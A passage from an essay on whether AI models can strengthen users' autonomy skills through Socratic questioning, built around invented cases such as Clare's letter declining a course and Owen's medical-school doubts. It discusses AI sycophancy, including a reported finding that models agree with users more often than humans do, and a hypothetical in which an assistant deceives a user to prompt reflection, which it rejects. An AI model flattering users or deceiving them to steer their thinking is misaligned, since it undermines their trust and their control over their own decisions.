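Clare's report of her own feelings may be the best evidence available even if she is a bad judge of them, because an assistant that has read only three sentences from her is a worse judge. So the first premise gives the assistant a reason to help her find out more, but not to replace her judgment with its own.

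The premise also concerns only evidence, and a person's right to decide doesn't depend on how good her evidence is. A man who is bad at arithmetic may still decide how to spend his wages. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers often base the right to direct one's own life on a person's potential for autonomy, or on her dignity, rather than on how far she has developed her capacities. On that view, Clare has as much right to turn down the course as anyone more reflective.

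### Training, and what psychologists call autonomy support

Few people would deny that some adults know their own minds better than others, but it is less obvious that an adult can improve with practice. Koralus mentions one encouraging result from economics, that the endowment effect (people's tendency to value a thing more highly because they own it) gets weaker in people with more trading experience. Practice seems to have made these traders less susceptible to one irrelevant influence on their choices.

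But a trader who overvalues his goods fails to sell them and learns from it the same day. Clare may not know for ten years whether she was right to turn down the course, and she will never see how her life would have gone if she had taken it. Practice may therefore teach people much less about large personal decisions than about prices. Experiments would have to test whether practice with an assistant teaches them anything that lasts.

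Even if the skills vary a great deal, an assistant that has read one message can't tell whether Clare has them.

Some developers and researchers already talk about chatbots that support autonomy, but they usually mean autonomy support as described in self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed. Deci and Ryan hold that people have basic psychological needs for autonomy, competence and connection with others. A person's motivation is autonomous when she does something willingly, because she enjoys it or thinks it worthwhile, and controlled when she does it out of pressure, guilt or hope of a reward. A teacher or doctor supports her autonomy by listening to her point of view, explaining the reasons for a request, offering choices and not pressuring her.

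*Supporting Autonomous Motivation for Physical Activity With Chatbots During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a feasibility study that used this theory, tested several versions of a chatbot combined with Google Fit, an app that tracks exercise. It reports promising early evidence that the combination can make people's motivation to exercise more autonomous, though it remained unclear which techniques work best.

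Meyers would ask whether someone runs willingly, but also how he came to want to run and whether he could change his mind if it no longer suited him. A man might enjoy every run and never have asked why he is so afraid of getting fat. The word "competence" is also misleading here, because in self-determination theory it means a person's sense of being effective at what she does, such as keeping up an exercise routine, rather than the skills Meyers has in mind.

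Hill's Deferential Wife shows how much the two ideas can differ. She serves her husband willingly and thinks it worthwhile. A psychologist would check whether she was motivated by guilt or fear of disapproval, but Hill's description mentions neither, so the wife might well count as autonomously motivated. A chatbot could then support her autonomy, in the psychologists' sense, by helping her feel more effective at housework.

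Health chatbots also tend to start with a goal. *Autonomy-supporting chatbots* (Basar, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) addresses "volitional behavior change", a phrase from its subtitle. Başar's doctoral research concerned chatbots that help people stop smoking or make safer choices about sex, according to Radboud University's *How a chatbot can give (ethical) advice on how to quit smoking*. Medical professionals have to give such a chatbot its context and structure in advance. This is sensible for smoking, because doctors know that stopping is good for people and many smokers want to stop. No profession knows whether Clare should train as a dental nurse, so nobody could supply a structure that would lead her to the right answer.

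### Questions that lean

An assistant trying to help Clare think without choosing her ends has to decide what to ask. "What would you do if your husband didn't mind either way?" is a sensible question, but it implies that his preference is an obstacle. "What do you enjoy most about being at home?" nudges her towards staying there. A string of questions about money, independence and her prospects at fifty would amount to an argument for taking the course, even if each ended by asking what she thought.

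Koralus explains that Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar and leading advocate of nudging, thinks it is pointless to wish nudges away because people always make choices within some frame. For example, somebody has to decide whether staff are in the pension plan or out of it by default. By the same reasoning, any question the assistant asks will nudge Clare, and an assistant that claims only to help her reflect is nudging her without admitting it.

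Koralus replies that framing is less powerful than popular books suggest. Psychologists work hard to find a change of wording that reliably alters people's choices, and some researchers have argued that no evidence for nudging remains after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. He also compares choices to cities, some of which were laid out by planners while others grew gradually as people built what they needed. He sees little point in calling both urban planning.

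This reply is hard to reconcile with his warning about AI. If nudges barely work, they are unlikely to lead to soft totalitarianism. Koralus could answer that an assistant that has talked to someone every day for a year has much more to work with than a printed form, but then its questions could also influence her more. The comparison with cities doesn't help much either. A developer trains an assistant deliberately, and if its questions slightly favour careers, they will do so for millions of people.

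An assistant can avoid the worst kinds of steering even if perfectly neutral questions don't exist. Suppose Clare wanted to accept the place because her husband thought they needed the money. If the assistant would congratulate her on accepting but question her about refusing, it is promoting careers. It should also be prepared to stop when she answers. If she says she has thought about it and likes her life, another question would suggest that she gave the wrong answer.

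The assistant should also be open about why it is asking, though not every philosopher thinks that deception and autonomy are incompatible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Sarah Buss's argument that a person can still do her own reasoning when someone has deliberately given her a false consideration, and that deception might even help her capacity for autonomy to flourish. For example, the assistant could get Clare to work out a full explanation by falsely telling her that colleges expect one from people who decline a place, and she would still do the thinking herself.

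John Christman's view is a better way to judge this trick. Roughly, he thinks a choice is autonomous only if the person would not feel alienated from the process that led to it. Clare would probably be angry to learn how the assistant had got her to reflect. She would also have good reason to distrust its next question, which matters if she is supposed to keep practising.

However carefully the assistant questions Clare, it still promotes reflection as an end. Philosophers often count autonomy as a virtue, but she may value it less. She might think that a good marriage depends on not examining every request a spouse makes. The assistant can stay neutral between the course and the home, but by questioning her it treats the decision as needing more thought. It needs her agreement to avoid imposing that judgement on her too.

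### Respect for a choice and hope for a skill

Khader's article helps clarify the claim about respect by separating two ways feminists use the idea of autonomy. The first is as an ideal of character. People who can imagine themselves in different social roles, and who take their own dissatisfaction seriously, are more likely to question how others treat them and are better at noticing when someone is trying to dominate them. The second is as a limit on paternalism, since a person's autonomy gives others a reason to leave her decisions to her.

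She argues that Oshana's kind of theory works badly for both purposes. If good social conditions are part of autonomy, oppressed people have less autonomy by definition. They then seem less entitled than their oppressors to run their own lives, and others may feel justified in being more suspicious of their decisions.

Khader directs her criticism at theories other than Meyers's. She notes that on theories like Meyers's, oppressed people are especially likely to lack autonomy, but only because of their upbringing, in which nobody encouraged them to develop the abilities, and not because of how autonomy is defined. Yet Khader also says that any theory on which oppressed people have less autonomy can lend support to coercing them. If skill earned respect, and Clare's husband were more skilled than Clare, he would have a better claim than she has to decide about the course.

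Meyers's theory can avoid this result if it treats low skill as a reason to offer help, not as a reason to give someone's choice less respect. A driving examiner requires only a modest standard before letting someone drive alone. Many licensed drivers would benefit from more lessons, but those who decline them should still be allowed to drive. Similarly, almost everyone could have more autonomy competency as an ideal of character, but a much lower standard is enough to protect a person's choices from paternalism. Clare appears to meet that standard. She is an adult, she knows what the letter will do, and nothing in her message suggests that anyone is forcing her.

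Khader doesn't draw this conclusion, and she might object to it. Some of her opponents distinguish two levels of autonomy, only one of which protects people from coercion. She calls the distinction ad hoc, because they draw it to save a theory that already has unwelcome consequences, and they could simply say that oppressed people lack opportunity. The objection has less force against Meyers, because she held from the beginning that skill comes in degrees, and because people have always advised adults whose decisions they had no right to make.

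The lower standard must still exclude some people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who has been brainwashed. Many would say that we still owe him basic respect, so we shouldn't harm or lie to him, but that we needn't help him carry out his demands. If Clare's upbringing had brainwashed her, an assistant might have no duty to write the letter, but nothing she has said comes close to showing that it did.

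So cultivating Clare's skills would respect her more than overriding her. It is harder to say whether it would respect her more than deferring would. An aunt who asks what Clare would have liked about the course is taking an interest in her, but a bank clerk who asks why she wants to withdraw her own money is being impertinent, even in the same tone of voice. Clare approached the assistant more as she would a clerk, so questioning her uninvited may show her less respect than simply writing the letter. If she accepts an offer to talk, the conversation can show her more respect than the letter alone, because it treats her as entitled to decide and her thoughts about the decision as worth hearing.

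### Users who don't want questions

This suggests that the assistant should write the letter first and make the offer afterwards. Holding back Clare's letter until she had answered three questions would resemble a third way to run a pension plan, in which the employer requires every worker to choose in or out before continuing with the paperwork. Koralus notes that one could object to this requirement as coercive, since people can't get on with what they came to do, and the same objection would apply to the assistant.

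According to Schiller and colleagues, Gabriel and his co-authors suggest that an assistant may propose a new way of acting on a user's behalf if it asks her permission. Asking permission would also suit questions about her life. The assistant could offer in one sentence to talk the decision through if she would find that useful. If she ignores the offer, it shouldn't repeat it in every later conversation.

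Users could also give permission in advance, through a setting that allows questions about large decisions. But the developer would have to choose a default, and the pension problem would return, because many people never look at their settings. If questions were off by default, someone like Irene, the clerk who never thinks to ask herself what she wants, would rarely get them, while leaving them on would bring them to many tired people who only wanted a letter. The developer could instead ask each new user once, in plain words and with no answer preselected. This would be slightly coercive, but it would take ten seconds and happen only once.

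Under any of these arrangements, the people with the weakest skills may still be the least likely to accept the offer. A woman who believes that her wishes don't matter is unlikely to spend twenty minutes exploring them. The offer will appeal most to people who already like to reflect, so the gap between the skilled and the unskilled might grow.

Pressing people who say no would be worse than accepting their refusal. A woman who finds it hard to refuse others would probably give in to a persistent assistant, as she gives in to her husband. The assistant would be exploiting the weakness it was supposed to help her overcome, and she would get more practice at doing as she is told.

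### What developers tell their models

In the constitution it released for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview and to care about their long-term well-being. Claude may let people rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want a lesson in writing it, but that changes if she has said she wants to improve.

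The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec take a similar position. The model should generally do what the user asks even if there seems to be a better way. If a conversation appears to conflict with the user's broader, long-term goals, the model should briefly point this out, then respect her decision. The Model Spec also forbids the model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda.

Clare would probably get her letter under either set of rules. OpenAI's rule would allow a short comment if she had said the week before that she wanted to earn her own living, but she hasn't. The rule doesn't cover people who have never worked out any long-term goals, because their requests can't conflict with goals they don't have.

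Anthropic's test, like Frankfurt's, has the problem that what people would endorse on reflection depends on how well they reflect. The Deferential Wife would happily endorse relying on an assistant for the rest of her life to write letters that put her husband first. If "on reflection" means reflecting as well as she now can, the test permits whatever her upbringing taught her to approve. If it means reflecting much better than she ever has, somebody else has to guess what she would endorse, and the guess could become an excuse for overriding her. Helping her to reflect, if she wants the help, at least lets her decide for herself what she endorses.

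### Whom to question

Suppose a developer has the assistant offer to talk whenever a woman mentions her husband's wishes. Clare's brother asks for a letter turning down a promotion because his wife wants him home by six, and gets it without comment, while Clare gets an offer of help with her thinking. She would be right to resent this, however polite the wording, because it is the extra scrutiny Khader warns about. It would be even worse if the assistant guessed from a user's name or religion that she was likely to be oppressed.

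Such a rule would also miss many of the people it could help, such as Martin, the surgeon. Nothing in his medical school applications would have marked him as a victim of oppression.

It would be fairer for an assistant to make the same brief offer to anyone about to make a certain kind of decision, such as leaving a job, giving up a training place or selling a home. More women than men might still see the offer if more women give up training for their families, but a man who did so would see it too. The developer would have to choose the decisions carefully, because a list that included leaving work but not accepting a third promotion would treat staying at home as the choice that needs explaining. Martin would have seen the offer only if it also appeared when people accepted something.

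The drawback of this fairness is that many people will see an offer they don't need. This drawback is small if the offer is one sentence after a finished letter. A full set of questions would be much harder to justify, because it would take time from everyone who had already thought the matter through.

### Better thinking or a better timetable

Suppose Clare accepts the offer, and it turns out that she has thought about the course for weeks and would love to do it. Her husband prefers her at home because he works until seven and nobody else can collect the children from school at three. She told the assistant she was content because she had made her peace with staying at home.

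More questions about her feelings would be pointless now. The assistant could instead look up whether the college runs the course in the evenings, or whether Clare could get help with childcare. If she agreed, it could add a line to the letter asking the college to keep her place for a year. These steps would give her new options without changing her skills.

Khader wants to distinguish clearly between people's circumstances and their ability to deliberate. She imagines a girl whom sexism has kept out of an advanced mathematics class, but who ends up taking it after going to the wrong room by mistake. The girl has gained an opportunity, but it would be odd to say she had exercised her autonomy. The same would be true of Clare if the assistant added the request for a later place to her letter without telling her. She might be glad of the place next year, but she would have had no part in getting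 it.

New options also don't always make up for what a person loses when others impose them. Khader criticizes theories that treat opportunities and self-government as parts of a single good, because they suggest that more of one can compensate for less of the other. If Clare really treasured her mornings at home, someone who pushed her into a good career would still have taken those mornings from her.

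A change in circumstances can also leave someone unable to act without betraying a part of herself. Meyers, borrowing a term from psychologists, calls this an identity conflict crisis. Khader gives the example of Lydia, who has always believed it admirable not to make a fuss about small things. For years, behaving this way has satisfied both her wish to act well and her wish to get on. If her workplace began to reward women who objected to sexism, those two wishes might conflict.

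Reflection could produce a similar conflict even if nothing around the person changed. Clare might realize late one evening that she badly wants to train and also wants to remain the wife who keeps the peace. The assistant can't be with her the next morning. It can still raise such subjects, as friends often do, but it should let her know that the conversation may be unsettling, and it would be wise to ask whether she has someone she trusts to talk to.

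An assistant can also do only so much about people's options. It can find an evening course if one exists, but it can't start one. If hundreds of women in Clare's town are turning down training because school ends at three, the town needs an after-school club, however good the women's autonomy skills are.

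## Socratic questioning as a way to exercise the skills

If Clare agrees to talk about the dental nursing course, the assistant needs questions to ask her. Most proposals for assistants that help people think for themselves borrow from Socrates, who questioned people about courage, justice and piety and claimed to have no wisdom to teach. Today, Socratic questioning means a sequence of questions that leads a person to state, test and revise her own view.

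### The steps

Suppose a man tells a friend that he has to lend his brother four thousand pounds. To get him to state his claim exactly, the friend first asks whether he means that he has to or that he would like to. The man says he has to. When the friend asks why, he says that family comes first.

That reason supports the loan only if refusing would mean putting family second. The man hasn't said this and may not have noticed that he assumes it. The friend can make the assumption explicit by asking, "So if you said no, you'd be letting him down?" The man agrees.

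The friend then tests the assumption with a counterexample, a case where it implies something the man doesn't believe. Last year his sister asked him for money to buy a horse, and he refused. The friend asks whether he let her down. He doesn't think so, because she couldn't afford to feed it. If no such case came to mind, the friend could ask him to take another viewpoint, such as his wife's, since half the money is hers.

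The man now has to revise something. He might decide to pay his brother's rent but not to invest in his bar, or he might make the loan after all for a better reason. The friend leaves the decision to him. His conclusion is a new claim, which they can question too.

The tone of the questions matters as much as their order. Francisco Lara, a philosopher at the University of Granada, contrasts two versions of the method in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2021). In Plato's early dialogues, Socrates shows people that they don't know what they thought they knew, which often makes them tense and hostile. In the *Theaetetus*, he compares himself to a midwife who helps other people give birth to ideas. Lara expects users to cooperate better with an assistant that takes the second approach.

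Therapists also use a version of the method in cognitive behavioural therapy, where it helps people examine evidence, identify assumptions, estimate probabilities and find other interpretations, according to *Comparing researcher-curated AI-drafted feedback styles for negative automatic thought believability*. If a patient is sure his colleagues despise him, a therapist might ask what they have actually said and how else he could explain their silence at lunch. He may resist direct correction, whereas a question may help him treat the thought as something he can test. Whether his colleagues despise him is a question of fact, but no fact will settle how much Clare should care about a career, even though she can check facts about the course.

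### Lara and Deckers's assistant

The best-known proposal for a Socratic questioner comes from a debate about moral enhancement, the use of technology to make people morally better. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers (2020) reject machines that would make moral decisions for people. They also criticize a milder idea, in which the user chooses some values and an adviser works out how to act on them. For example, someone who wants to be a good Catholic but doesn't know which principles apply could consult an adviser that Catholic experts designed. Lara and Deckers object that the user wouldn't need to understand how the adviser got from his values to its advice. If it stopped working, he might decide no better than before. It also wouldn't encourage him to question the values he began with.

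In the Socratic proposal, the user suggests a solution to his problem, the assistant questions it, and the user decides, so he has "the first and the final word". The assistant would check the facts behind his judgement, point out words he was using loosely, look for faults in his logic, and tell him what ethical theories and common opinion say. Sample questions include "What makes you think that?" and "Are you aware that both assertions are contradictory?" The assistant would also use sensors to warn him when he was too tired or hungry to think well, or when the room was too noisy. Once he had decided, it would advise him on how to carry out the decision.

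Most of this exercises reasoning. The warnings about tiredness relate to introspection, but sensors detect the tiredness, so a man who learns from a wristband that he is exhausted hasn't become any better at noticing it himself. Advice on carrying out a decision gives him a plan, but he may still lack the resolve to follow it.

Lara and Deckers also suggest using virtual reality to let the user experience other people's situations more vividly. Lara's 2021 article makes this part of a further aim for the assistant, cognitive empathy, which is the ability to understand how another person thinks and feels without necessarily wanting to help. This is closer to what Meyers means by imagination. Lara counts it as an advantage that the headset would demand very little imaginative effort, but this is a drawback for a user who needs practice in imagining.

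### Films a person wants to want

Lara and Deckers address moral judgement, but a person can reason well about right and wrong and still follow a career that doesn't suit him. Lara and del Valle (2026) apply Socratic questioning to personal preferences in *Are You Sure This is What You Really Want?* They discuss recommender systems, which suggest films, music or products. Many of these systems guess what people like from their clicks, so they keep offering more of the same. Asking for ratings helps a little, but a man who is shown only romantic films can't use ratings to say that he would like to become interested in history.

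The proposed solution is a chatbot that tells the user which preferences his past choices seem to reflect and invites him to correct it. In the sample conversation, a man wants a film for the evening. The chatbot tells him, among other things, that he seems to prefer philosophically rich films to easy entertainment, and likes science fiction about how technology changes people. He replies that he also enjoys action and visual effects. The chatbot adds this to the list, points out that it conflicts with his preference for philosophical films, and asks him to rank them. He ranks philosophy first and gets his recommendations.

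In the sample conversation, the user practises a little introspection by noticing something his viewing history didn't show. But the system never asks him why philosophy comes first. It also opened with a flattering description of him, which he may have accepted because he would like to be that sort of person. Lara and del Valle want users to be consistent, examine the consequences of their preferences and consider alternatives, but the conversation tests only consistency. Their idea of wanting to want something comes from Frankfurt and has a familiar problem, since Hill's Deferential Wife could rank her husband's favourite films first without inconsistency.

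### How Maike chooses a question

Neither proposal explains in much detail how software would find a good question. *Maike* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) explains this for a narrower task. Maike is a chatbot that asks students questions to help them improve their essays, without writing any of the text.

The system starts with argument mining, which means finding the arguments in a text automatically. A language model divides the student's essay into claims, premises (the reasons for the claims) and counterarguments, and judges the quality of each. Another part of the system matches each weakness to a teaching strategy, such as asking for evidence, requesting clarification or bringing out an assumption. The system then generates several questions that fit the strategy and selects one. It discusses that question with the student until she gives a satisfactory answer, and she revises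 the essay herself.

In one example, a student argues that social media can improve critical thinking, partly because some people write long posts, "which might show deep thinking". Maike identifies this as a weak premise and asks how anyone could tell whether these people are thinking critically or just expressing strong opinions. The student suggests that writing a lot means they have thought about it. Maike replies that it doesn't always, and asks what evidence would show the difference. The student proposes looking for facts or more than one side of the question, and adds this to her essay.

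The models are small enough to run on the student's own computer, so her essay needn't go to a company's servers. This privacy would matter even more if she were writing about something personal, such as her marriage. So far, Favero and colleagues have tested the system only offline and with simulated students.

Maike's design would transfer only partly to personal decisions. Argument mining depends on what a person has written, and he may have left out the most important consideration. Teachers also broadly agree about what makes an essay's argument good, which gives the system some basis for deciding when an answer is satisfactory, but there is no similar basis for deciding whether someone's reason for becoming a doctor is good enough. If the system treated a medical school application as an essay, it would help the applicant argue more convincingly for a career he might not want.

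### An illustration: the medical-school application

The following conversation is invented. Owen is a third-year student whose mother is a family doctor. Like Martin, he has never considered another career. He asks an assistant to improve the opening paragraph of his application to medical school. It does, then offers to talk about the decision itself if he would find that useful. He has three weeks until the deadline and accepts.

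The assistant asks him to finish the sentence "I want to be a doctor because" as if the admissions committee would never see it. He writes that he wants to help people. The assistant then asks what medicine would let him do for them that other work wouldn't. This question exercises reasoning because he has to compare medicine with something else. He answers that a doctor can treat people, and adds that at least he wouldn't have to explain the choice to anyone at home.

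The assistant asks what he thinks would happen if he had to explain. He says his mother would be devastated. The assistant asks whether she has ever said so, which also exercises reasoning because it requires him to look for evidence behind an assumption. She hasn't, as far as he can remember. She once told him not to do it for her sake, but he took that as politeness.

The assistant exercises Owen's introspection by asking, "Think back over your hospital placement. When did the time go quickly, and when did it drag?" Owen says that the ward rounds dragged, though everyone was tired by then, and that the time went quickly on the afternoon he organized a rota for the volunteers who drive patients to their appointments. The assistant leaves him to work out what this means and asks, "You said you wanted to help people. Did the rota help anyone?" He says that it got thirty patients to the clinic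 who might otherwise have missed it.

To exercise imagination, the assistant asks Owen what he would look into by the weekend if every medical school had closed that morning. Owen takes a while to answer. He says he doesn't know, but that it would probably have something to do with how people run hospitals.

The question "Is there anything small you could do before the deadline that would tell you more, and what might stop you?" begins to exercise volition. Owen could ask the manager of the outpatient clinic about her job, but he might hold back because she knows his mother. He decides to write to the manager on Monday anyway, and to carry on with the application in the meantime.

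Nothing in the conversation shows that Owen shouldn't be a doctor. He may have disliked the ward rounds because he was sleeping badly, and plenty of good surgeons must have enjoyed organizing a rota. If he talks to the manager and then applies to medical school with more conviction, the questions will have helped him as much as if he had changed his mind.

### What the questions don't train

Owen used reasoning throughout, even when a question was supposed to exercise another skill. When the assistant asked about his placement, he may have remembered how he felt or worked out how a tired student would have felt, and his answer would look the same on the screen either way.

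*Rage against the authority machines* describes a later proposal by Lara and Rodríguez-López to judge "Socratic nudges" by how much they increase the user's "argumentative productivity". By that standard, Owen would have done very well if he had come up with twenty arguments for medicine. Benson's student could also produce good arguments for spending more on her hair. People who already argue fluently may need practice in the other skills more than in arguing.

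Introspection is hard to train by Socratic questioning because the questioning starts from something a person can already state. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* criticizes many proposed moral assistants for relying on a fixed set of values, when people's values often change and people may not recognize all the values they hold. An assistant could suggest that Owen spend a fortnight writing a line about how he feels right after each shift, before he has time to explain the feeling. They could then look at the notes together. The assistant should let him find his own words, because if it suggests "bored" or "anxious", he may adopt the label without checking whether it fits.

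It is hard to imagine a kind of work without knowing something about it. In *The Maieutic Machine*, Rossi suggests that an AI system could ask people facing an ethical problem, "Whose perspective may be missing?" The question is good, but Owen can't answer it with a speech therapist's perspective if he has never met one. The assistant could describe an ordinary day in several kinds of work he hasn't considered, including the dull parts, and ask him to picture himself doing each. One of the examples should be a doctor who is glad of her choice, or the exercise will look like an attempt to talk him out of medicine. Spending a day with a speech therapist would be even better than reading a description.

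Volition is the hardest skill to train in conversation. Lara and Deckers admit that their assistant can't directly remove the strong emotions or weak will that stop people from doing what they think is right. But they say that a good argument can change how people feel, and Lara adds that people are more strongly moved by conclusions they have worked out for themselves. This may be true of someone who is undecided. It is less helpful to a woman who already knows what she wants but gives way as soon as her family objects, because she has the argument and lacks practice in standing by it.

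Lara and del Valle go further and say that their system should not shape the user's motivation, only support the competence of someone who already wants to deliberate well. Meyers, however, counts resolve among the skills, so an assistant can help someone practise it without deciding what she should resolve to do. Owen could rehearse the conversation with his mother while the assistant plays her part and objects. He might practise saying that he hasn't decided yet and will tell her when he has. But he won't know whether he can hold firm until he talks to her, unlike the student in Burrow's example of self-defence, who knows during practice that she has broken the grip on her wrist.

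### Leading questions

One of the assistant's questions to Owen, "Did the rota help anyone?", was poor. Its answer was obvious, and it came just after he had described the afternoon he enjoyed, so it pushed him towards hospital management. The assistant could have balanced it by asking what he would miss about the wards. A fair questioner tests every option in the same way, including one that has just begun to look attractive.

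Some of Lara and Deckers's sample questions are much more leading. "Are you aware that your assertion has no scientific basis?" is really an accusation. "Do you know that this is not a common value?" is worse for the people Meyers worries about, those with weak autonomy skills, because they tend to back away from any priority that seems abnormal. A woman who had at last admitted that she didn't want children might take it back. Lara and Deckers want users to think harder when they depart from common opinion, without the system favouring that opinion, but even this asks more of unconventional people than of conventional ones.

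Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, observe that testing judgements for ethical plausibility brings in moral content, even though Lara and Deckers mean to present the test neutrally. Lara and del Valle accept part of this criticism. They say their standards aren't free of values, since the standards require a person to examine her preferences, respond to evidence and consider alternatives. But they think this commits the system only to conditions for making a preference her own, not to any particular preference.

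Meyers gave a similar answer when Benson said that Meyers's theory wasn't neutral, and it is a good answer to the charge that the assistant has a favourite career. But it doesn't address bias in how the assistant words its questions. The question about the rota met all of Lara and del Valle's standards and was still slanted. A developer would have to check for this by giving the assistant matched cases, such as one student who wants to leave medicine and another who wants to enter it, and comparing the questions they get.

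### A questioner that agrees too easily

A language model may also fail to challenge people at all. Training on human feedback rewards answers people like, which teaches models to flatter and agree with users. *How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning* reports a comparison in which 11 leading models agreed with users' statements about 50 per cent more often than humans did. People who received the agreeable replies trusted them more and came back for more.

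This tendency could remove the most useful step of Socratic questioning, even if the assistant still asks questions. Suppose Owen had said he had always known he would be a doctor. An agreeable assistant might reply that such certainty is rare and ask which branch of medicine excites him most. He might enjoy answering, but the question wouldn't test anything he had said.

In 2021, Lara thought that human teachers were still better at conversation because virtual assistants were slow and missed many nuances. Models now converse much more fluently, which makes their failures harder to notice. *Promise, Mimicry, and Surveillance*, an article on medical education, calls this the "mimicry trap". A system can ask a well-ordered series of follow-up questions without improving the learner's reasoning, and both learners and teachers may mistake its fluency for good teaching. Asking learners whether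 they liked the conversation won't reveal the problem.

*A Novel Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Generative AI Tool (Socrates 2.0)* describes a system in which one AI agent talks to the user about an unhelpful belief while a second agent, hidden from the user, monitors the dialogue and tells the first how to improve it. The design copies a way of training therapists in which a supervisor watches a session and gives advice through an earpiece. The supervising agent could, for example, detect that the first had accepted three answers in a row without testing any of them. However, both agents use the same underlying model, so the supervising agent may share some of the faults it is supposed to catch.

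Simply instructing a model to disagree more would harm other users. Wald's account of self-trust suggests that a woman who has learned to doubt her own judgement may hear every question as a sign that she has got something wrong. When she reaches a sound conclusion, the assistant should be able to say that her reasons support it, without asking more questions. This differs from flattery because the assistant can point to those reasons.

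### Depending on the questioner

Lara expects practice in this kind of dialogue to enable people to decide critically without help, but a user might instead learn to wait for the questions. Irene, the post office clerk, could answer very well when a friend asked what she would change, but she wasn't in the habit of asking herself. If an assistant always asked first, she would get no practice in asking, which is the part she most needs to practise.

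*Limitations of Computational Morality* quotes a related distinction from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who thinks it is easier to use AI to act as if one had some special intelligence than to improve one's own mind. Owen may reflect impressively at his desk with the assistant open, but then agree to the next thing his mother suggests at dinner.

An assistant could gradually leave the questioning to the user. The second time, it might ask Owen what he thinks he should ask himself, and add a question only if he has missed something important. Later it could wait to respond until he has written down his own questions and answers. Some people will prefer to keep using the assistant, just as some always talk decisions over with a sister. That needn't be a failure, since Meyers never required autonomous people to think alone. But someone who can't begin without the assistant has acquired very little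 of the skill.

Lara and Deckers expect users to trust an effective machine more than a human adviser, and they welcome this because it would make good arguments more persuasive. They conclude that "resisting the force of reason will be much more difficult". This seems to conflict with the method's aim of leaving people in charge, because the better the assistant's reputation, the harder a person who habitually defers to authority will find it to disagree.

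Lara's position has changed. In 2020 he and Deckers suggested that people would trust an assistant more if its personality and language matched theirs. A year later he argued that an assistant should not imitate users' emotions or have a human or animal form, because attachment could make people dependent or easier to manipulate. By 2026, he and del Valle were citing undue trust in machines as a reason for assistants to ask questions rather than give advice. The later view fits Meyers's theory better. A reserved, slightly dull assistant will probably attract fewer users, but its users will find it easier to disagree with.

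A machine questioner also has advantages over a human one. Lara notes that it is available at any hour and may suit people who are too shy or irritable to work well with an instructor. It could be especially useful to someone whose friends all share the assumptions she needs to examine. Lara and del Valle concede that it can't replace other people, who have different lives and opinions and often correct mistakes that a person wouldn't catch by reflecting alone.

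### When a plain answer is better

If Owen asks whether a particular medical school requires chemistry, the assistant should tell him. Asking why he thinks chemistry might matter would waste his time, and he already has the skills to use the answer.

*The critical-thinking paradox in generative AI-integrated learning* proposes that when students' work calls for analysis, evaluation or critical reflection, AI should question them and offer counterarguments but leave the thinking to them, because they learn by doing it. Counterarguments can help with personal decisions too. If Owen asked for the best argument against becoming a doctor, a clear paragraph about the years of training and night shifts could give him more to think about than five questions designed to lead him to the same points. He would still have to decide whether the argument applied to him.

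Socratic questioning also takes time and effort. In *An Exploratory Qualitative Study of Postgraduate Nursing Students' Experiences of Using GenAI*, half of the students had asked a chatbot to question them instead of giving answers, and they valued it, but two students warned that it took a long time or needed considerable adaptation. A user with an application due at midnight needs a finished paragraph. Someone who has just lost her job may need to know how to claim benefits before she considers what work means to her.

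Lara and del Valle recognize that many people won't want to be questioned before they can watch a film. They suggest making the questioning milder or letting users switch it off. They hope people will value conclusions they have reached themselves, but admit that companies that make money by keeping users engaged may have little reason to offer such a system. Nautilus' *Can AI Help Us Be Better People?* reports that some companies had contacted Lara about his Socratic assistant, but none had developed it commercially. Lara accepts that it will appeal mainly to people who already believe in examining their lives.

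An assistant can also answer the question and then hint at a point the user might want to explore, as the chatbot described in *Suggestive answers strategy in human-chatbot interaction* does. After telling Owen that the school requires chemistry, the assistant might mention that the school also asks applicants what other careers they have considered. He can follow this up or ignore it. The hint still directs his attention, and a company could easily use the same technique to keep people talking, so the assistant should offer one only when it bears on his decision.

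## Whether assistants strengthen or weaken the skills

Suppose Owen tells his flatmate a month later that the assistant really made him think about medicine. He could mean several things, which researchers who study AI assistants often fail to distinguish.

After talking with an assistant, a user may feel that he reflected (felt reflection), which researchers can find out by asking him. He may also have reflected more while the assistant was questioning him (assisted reflection), and someone who read the conversation could check whether he gave reasons and considered alternatives. He may have become better at reflecting, so that he now does it well without the assistant (unaided performance). Or he may use the skills unprompted in other decisions about his own life, such as whether to move in with his girlfriend (transfer).

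Only a person's ability to reflect without help, and to apply the skills to new situations, would show that their autonomy competency had grown. A transcript of Irene's conversation with her friend about running the post office would look impressive even if she never asked herself such a question again.

### A personal decision in the laboratory

Most experiments with questioning assistants use coursework. *Thinking Assistants* (Park, Subramonyam and Kulkarni, 2023) is an early exception. The paper first appeared online in 2023, but its experiment used o1-mini, an OpenAI model released in 2024 that newer models have long since surpassed.

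The experiment had 80 adult participants, recruited online, and the analysis covered 78 of them. Participants considered whether professional success or work-life balance would matter more to them over the next five years. One group wrote their thoughts in an empty text box. The others talked to a chatbot that asked questions, gave advice, or did both. Each session lasted at least five minutes, and those using a chatbot had to exchange at least ten messages with it.

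Two raters, who weren't told which group each text came from, counted an average of 2.7 reasons and strategies per text. People whose chatbot combined questions with advice produced significantly more with its help than each of the other groups. But the groups didn't differ significantly in how deeply participants said they had thought or whether they felt they had gained new insights.

The count is a rough measure because it included any strategies that people discussed with the chatbot, and a chatbot that gives advice supplies some of these itself. Someone who takes up four of its suggestions may not have imagined any of them. A second set of raters compared the conversations that had questions and advice with those that had only questions, and found no significant difference in how much effort people put into their answers.

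Questions alone worked badly. Some participants found them hard to answer and said they "weren't really going anywhere". Owen had the same difficulty with careers he knew nothing about. But 8 of the 20 people who got only advice complained that the messages were too long or didn't help them reflect.

Park and colleagues say their combined assistant was better at guiding people to make important decisions, but their experiment didn't assess anyone's decision. They also didn't check whether a participant who chose work-life balance was still answering emails at midnight a month later, or whether she approached her next decision differently.

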